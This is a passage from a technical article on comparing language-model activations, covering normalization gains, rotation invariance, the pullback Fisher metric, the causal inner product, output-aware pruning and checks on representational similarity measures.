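Three of the four tokens in the earlier example were A = (10, 1), B = (10, −1) and C = (14, 1). Suppose the next normalization has gains of 0.1 and 1. It also divides each token by its size, which we can leave out because it doesn't affect cosines. The gains turn the tokens into (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.4, 1). The cosine of A and B is now 0 and that of A and C is 0.986, whereas standardization gave 0 for both pairs.

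Standardization makes both coordinates vary equally, but in the next block's input the outlier coordinate varies only a fifth as much as the other. The disagreement remains after applying the gains and then centring the four tokens, which gives cosines of −0.92 for A and B and 0.92 for A and C.

Qiu and colleagues report that outlier dimensions typically have small gains, as low as 0.004 in one case.

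Scaling activations by the gains alone can mislead, however, because the next weight matrix can undo the gains. For example, one model might have gains of 0.1 and 1, and a second might have gains of 1 and 1 but weights ten times smaller for the first coordinate. The two models compute the same function, yet after the gains are applied, the cosine of A and B is 0 in the first model and 0.98 in the second. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) states that, at the final layer, we can multiply the gains and offsets by any nonzero factors, one per coordinate, and divide the output weights by the same factors without changing any logit.

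The remedy is to include the weights and compare $N(x)W$, where $N$ is RMSNorm without its gains and $W$ is the next matrix with the gains folded in. The squared distance between two tokens is then

$$\|N(x)W - N(y)W\|^2 = \big(N(x)-N(y)\big)\,WW^\top\big(N(x)-N(y)\big)^\top$$

A rotation of the residual stream cancels in $N(x)W$, as it does when the model runs, so this distance passes the invariance test for rotations and gain folding.

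$W$ needs to be chosen with some care, because the vectors inside a block can change without changing the block's output. An attention head's value matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the output matrix is multiplied by the inverse, so distances computed from the value matrix alone are arbitrary. The product of the two matrices stays the same under this change, so distances computed from it do too. In a gated feed-forward block, the gated branch's matrix is the safer choice, because the neurons of the other branch can be rescaled in the same way.

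Even with a good choice of $W$, the distance covers only what one block reads, and a later block may depend on a direction that the next block doesn't use. The distance also doesn't account for what the block does with its input.

Scale matters less if the comparison is learned. *Structural probes* learn a matrix that makes the distances between words match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that such a probe can absorb three of LayerNorm's four operations (centring, gains and offsets). This leaves only the division by each token's size, and in GPT-2 the probes performed almost the same with and without the normalization.

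### Measuring the effect on the predictions

To cover everything the model does after a given layer, we can change an activation slightly and see how far the predictions move. Write the change as a column *v*, and let $\delta_t$ be the resulting change in the logit of token *t*, whose original probability is $p_t$. Putting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') = \log\sum_t p_t\,e^{\delta_t} - \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t$$

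For small changes, the first term is approximately the average of the $\delta_t$ plus half their variance, both weighted by the probabilities. The second term subtracts the average, so only half the variance is left:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

This makes sense, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Then $\delta \approx Jv$, and

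$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') \approx \tfrac12\,v^\top G\,v, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

*FishBack* (2026) proves this formula for edits at any layer and calls *G* the pullback Fisher metric. The formula uses only first derivatives, although the layers between the activation and the output are far from linear. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that it is still exact to second order because the KL divergence is at its minimum when *v* = 0, so the network's second derivatives don't affect the second-order term.

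The formula is also accurate in practice. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured KL divergences for 99 small changes in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

Rotation doesn't affect the result. In a rotated model, *v* becomes $Q^\top v$ and *J* becomes *JQ*, so

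$$(Q^\top v)^\top (JQ)^\top F\,(JQ)\,(Q^\top v) = v^\top J^\top F J\,v$$

We can apply the measure to the four tokens, including D = (14, −1). Suppose a toy model without normalization has two possible next words. The logit of the first is $0.1x_1 + x_2 - 2$, and the logit of the second is always 0. At A the two words are equally likely.

| Token compared with A | Plain distance | Standardized distance | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
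|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D | 4.47 | 2.83 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

B is the closest to A by plain distance, and B and C are tied by standardized distance. But when the activations are judged by their effect on the model's predictions, C is by far the closest to A and B is the furthest.

### What each distance assumes

Every distance of this kind makes an implicit assumption about *G*. If *v* is the difference between two activations, the squared standardized distance is

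$$\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} = v^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2},\ldots,\frac{1}{\sigma_d^2}\right) v$$

This matches the effect on the output only if *G* is proportional to that diagonal matrix. One standard deviation in any coordinate would have to move the predictions equally far, no two coordinates could reinforce or cancel each other, and all of this would have to hold at every token. In the toy model, *G* at A is proportional to

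$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

whereas standardization assumes 0.25 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It overstates the effect of the outlier 25-fold relative to the other coordinate. It also misses that the two can cancel: raising the first coordinate by 10 and lowering the second by 1 changes nothing.

| Comparison | Assumed *G*, up to a common factor |
|---|---|
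| Plain Euclidean distance | The identity matrix |
| Standardized distance | $1/\sigma_i^2$ on the diagonal, zero elsewhere |
| Distance after whitening | The inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Distance between normalized vectors after the gains | $g_i^2$ on the diagonal, zero elsewhere |
| Distance between normalized vectors after the next matrix | $WW^\top$ |

The first three rows apply to raw activations, and the last two to vectors that the model has already divided by their size. Plain distance is no more neutral than the alternatives, because it assumes that a step of a given length has the same effect in every direction.

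### Limits of the local measure

The prediction is accurate only for small changes. If the logit in the toy model moved by 10, the formula would give 12.5, but the true KL divergence would be 4.3. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) notes that larger moves require adding up the effect along a path, and that a straight path gives only an upper bound on the distance between the predictions. When two tokens' activations are far apart, it is simpler to replace one with the other and compare the outputs directly.

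*G* also depends on the token, because both *J* and the probabilities do. With two possible words, the effect of a small change in the logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the words are equally likely but about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. A measure based on *G* therefore gives very little weight to tokens at which one next word has nearly all the probability, even if the activation there holds information that the model uses later.

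Attention carries information forward, so a change at one token can affect the predictions at all later ones, and researchers have to decide which predictions to count. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds up the effect of a change on every position it can reach and averages over texts. Including later positions matters especially for massive activations, whose main role seems to be attracting attention from later tokens. A measure that counts only the prediction of the next word after such a token could miss most of their effect.

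We seldom need all of *G*, which has nearly 17 million entries per token when the activation has 4,096 coordinates. For a single change *v*, one extra pass through the model gives *Jv*, and the variance of its entries gives the predicted effect. To estimate *G* itself, we can draw many words from the model's predictions, compute the gradient of each word's log-probability with respect to the activation, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the products.

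*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* estimates an average *G* per layer in roughly this way, using one sampled word per token. This took nine minutes on one graphics card for Llama-3.1-8B. To test how much averaging loses, the researchers also estimated separate matrices for 128 tokens. The average and the separate matrices gave largely the same sets of directions to which the output was sensitive. That supports using an average to rank directions over a whole text, but it doesn't show that the average is accurate for comparing two particular tokens.

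### Why the last layer is less fixed than it looks

The last layer may seem the natural place to compare activations, since only the output matrix comes after it. But the output matrix can absorb any invertible change *A* to the normalized activation *u*, as every matrix after a normalization can:

$$(uA)(A^{-1}W_{\text{head}}) = u\,W_{\text{head}}$$

The cosine between two final activations therefore depends on how the model happens to divide the work between the activations and the output matrix.

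Harald Steck and two colleagues at Netflix raised the same problem for recommendation systems in 2024. They studied linear models that represent users and items as vectors and predict preferences from dot products. Under one common penalty on large weights, rescaling the hidden coordinates of one set of vectors and reversing this in the other changes neither the predictions nor the training loss, but it can change the cosine similarities, so they have no definite value. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of scale makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Steck and his colleagues warned against using cosine similarity blindly on learned vectors.

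Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch dealt with this freedom in language models in a 2023 paper on linear representations. They looked for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. Let $w_t$ be the column of the output matrix for token *t*, and let $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ be the covariance of these columns over the vocabulary, with every token counted equally. Their *causal inner product* of two directions *a* and *b* in the space of those columns is

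$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,b$$

The derivation of this form assumes that such concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. For activations, the matching inner product uses $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ itself. Both inner products stay the same under any invertible *A*, because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

The causal inner product is closely related to *G*. After the final normalization, the Jacobian is just the output matrix, so *G* is also a covariance of the columns $w_t$, but with each token weighted by its probability:

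$$G = \sum_t p_t\,(w_t-\bar w)(w_t-\bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_t p_t\,w_t$$

If every token has the same probability, this becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$. The causal inner product is therefore a fixed geometry for the whole model, which makes it convenient for comparing directions across texts. However, it gives a word the model would never produce in a given context as much weight as the most likely one.

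Fewer changes of coordinates are allowed before the final normalization, because only a rotation and a common scale factor pass through it. Cosines in the residual stream are therefore well defined, but they need not match similarity in the output. Length is the clearest example of a mismatch between activations and output. Multiplying a final activation by 2 doubles its distance from zero, but the normalization removes the factor. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by rescaling the final activations of two models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The ordinary model's loss stayed at 8.50, while the loss of the model trained without the final normalization rose from 11.02 to 98.36.

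### What the output matrix does to an analysis

Houghton and colleagues split representations into parts for the word, its class (noun or verb) and their interaction. They repeated the measurement on the logits, which they got by applying the output matrix to the same tokens' representations, because they held that a hidden layer is meaningful only relative to the computation that uses it. Standardization lowers the class share, as we saw earlier, and the logits provide a way to judge that change.

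| Model | Class share, raw | Class share, standardized | Class share, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
| BabyLM 350M | 0.068 | 0.066 | 0.146 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.123 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.143 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.135 |

In all six models, the raw share is closer than the standardized share to the share in the logits. In the two larger Pythia models, the raw share nearly matches the logits, and standardization makes the match worse. Standardization hardly changes the interaction share, which also differs by at most 0.045 between the hidden layer and the logits, so Houghton and colleagues' main claim doesn't depend on where they measured it.

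This is only one comparison, in two families of small models, and a share of squared length in the logits presumably counts unlikely words as much as likely ones. But it directly checks standardization against the output, and standardization does not perform better. For grammatical subject and object roles, the hidden and output shares were mostly close. The exception was Pythia 160M, where the class share fell from 0.078 in the standardized hidden layer to 0.026 in the logits.

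Normalization can matter even more than the output matrix. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, applied GPT-2's output matrix to activations from different depths and counted how often the top word was the actual next word. For the last block, accuracy was 12.49% on unnormalized activations and 38.58%, the model's normal accuracy, with the final LayerNorm. The tenth layer scored 22.54% without normalization, so someone who skipped that step might conclude that the last block destroys information.

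In GPT-2, this improvement must come from LayerNorm's centring, gains and offsets, which treat some directions differently from others. It cannot come from LayerNorm's division, because dividing a token's activation by a positive number divides all its logits by the same number and leaves the top word unchanged.

Du and Ma's other test had the opposite result. They fed activations from the fifth layer of T5-small, an older text encoder, to a separately trained decoder and measured how many of the original words it recovered.

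| Treatment of the T5 activations | Words recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 78.82% |
| One scale for the whole text | 64.90% |
| One scale for each token, no gains | 99.97% |
| T5's own final normalization | 100.00% |

Here nearly all of the effect comes from dividing by each token's size, and the gains add almost nothing. The typical size of a coordinate was about 66 at the median token but about 1,700 at the 99th percentile, so no single scale can suit both. Standardization has the same weakness because it divides a given coordinate by the same number for every token.

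Applying the final normalization does not improve accuracy at every layer, though. In GPT-2's fifth layer, it lowered accuracy from 11.64% to 7.15%. The model never applies the final normalization to those activations, and the next block uses its own normalization with different gains. An analysis of a middle layer should use the normalization that comes next.

### Choosing directions by size or by effect

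Pruning gives a more demanding test, because the model has to run without the directions that a method judges unimportant. SliceGPT removes the directions in which the activations are smallest. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* also takes account of the average *G*. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the method minimizes

$$(u^\top C\,u)\,(u^\top G\,u)$$

where *C* is the average of the activations' outer products. The first factor is how large the activations are along *u*, and the second is how sensitive the output is to a change along *u*. If *G* is the identity matrix, the criterion reduces to SliceGPT's.

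The researchers compared the two methods on five instruction-tuned models, removing 10% to 30% of the stream's width. The output-aware method had lower KL divergence from the original model and lower perplexity in every case. With 30% removed from Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose from the full model's 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT and 30.14 with the output-aware method. They also held the size of the removed part fixed and varied only its direction. Removing directions with a larger predicted effect under *G* generally changed the output more.

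So size alone is not a reliable measure of importance, but it is a decent one. In that comparison, average accuracy on seven question sets rose only from 47.4% to 49.4%, and at 10% pruning of Phi-3 Medium, SliceGPT was slightly more accurate. Neither method was tested with standardized activations, so the results don't show whether standardizing before choosing directions would have helped or hurt.

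### Do similarity scores track behaviour?

The same question arises when researchers compare whole models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, which introduced the effect test used here, found that CKA often stayed high after the researchers deleted low-variance principal components that the model needed for accurate answers. CCA tended to be too sensitive to differences between training runs that had little effect on behaviour. The orthogonal Procrustes distance did well in most of the tests.

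CKA can also be low for models that behave alike. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving the activations of some inputs far in one direction can greatly reduce CKA, even if a linear classifier can separate the classes as well as before. Such a group can occur naturally when a few tokens have massive activations.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, examined the link on a larger scale, using 58 image-recognition models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by *stitching*, which means feeding one network's activations through a small trained layer into the rest of another network. They then divided the resulting accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy. They measured representational similarity by how well a map of a given kind could reconstruct one set of activations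 from the other.

As the reconstruction approached perfection, the chance that stitching kept at least 95% of the accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with quite different activations also worked well together, because networks can solve the same task while keeping or discarding different irrelevant details. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function. CKA tracked their reconstruction score closely when the map allowed rotation and uniform rescaling (squared correlation 0.937).

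The guarantee applies only near perfect reconstruction, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that CKA can stay high when accuracy falls. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 1, and the output depends only on the second. A copy that keeps only the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance but loses everything the output needs. Almudévar and Ortega didn't test transformers, so we don't know how outlier dimensions would affect the relationship.

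Comparing outputs directly avoids dependence on how the activations are scaled. For each of ten language models, Picozzi computed the distances between the model's next-word predictions for the same set of texts, then measured how much the models agreed on which texts were close together. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. When Picozzi stretched the activations unevenly and reversed the change later in the model, the correlation for activations fell while the correlation for outputs stayed the same.

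That test is stricter than the invariance test for the residual stream, where an ordinary transformer's weights cannot absorb uneven stretching. A rotation would have left the distances unchanged. Models trained to predict similar text would also be expected to agree most in their predictions. Comparing outputs shows whether two models behave alike, but not whether they reach their predictions in the same way.

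### Checking an analysis

If an analysis rescales or deletes outlier dimensions, these results suggest first repeating it on a rotated copy. If it uses only saved activations, we can multiply them by a random orthogonal matrix and rerun the same code. If it also uses weights or runs the model, we need to fold the gains, rotate the weights and confirm that the logits match to within rounding error. Reordering the coordinates is not enough, since standardization gives the same results in any order.

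Before comparing the results, we map any directions back to the original coordinates. A score that involves no random training should agree across bases to within rounding. A randomly trained method, such as an SAE, needs several runs in each basis. If the result changes with the basis, it may still be true of the original coordinates, but the researcher should present it as a claim about those coordinates and not about the function the model computes.

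The next step is to report the raw and corrected results side by side, along with where in the block the activations came from and whether the gains had been applied, so readers can see which claims depend on the correction. To decide between the versions, we can take a sample of token pairs, replace one token's activation with the other's during a run, and record the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the replacement. The version whose distances have the higher rank correlation with those divergences is the better guide to the model's behaviour at that layer. The divergences have to include predictions at later tokens, and the comparison works best if we put tokens with massive activations in a separate group.

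Finally, any direction that the analysis identifies should be converted to raw units before it is added to the model's activations. In the toy model, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has 1, so edits of length 1 along each standardized coordinate become (2, 0) and (0, 1) in raw units. These edits have very different effects on the predictions at A, with KL divergences of 0.005 and 0.12, respectively.

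Random edits of the same raw length are a useful control. Random edits with the same covariance as the activations are another, because the activations may hardly vary along a purely random direction. Testing several edit sizes also helps. As long as the local formula holds, doubling an edit should roughly quadruple the KL divergence. At sizes where it doesn't, *G* no longer predicts the effect, and the comparison should rely only on the measured change in the output.
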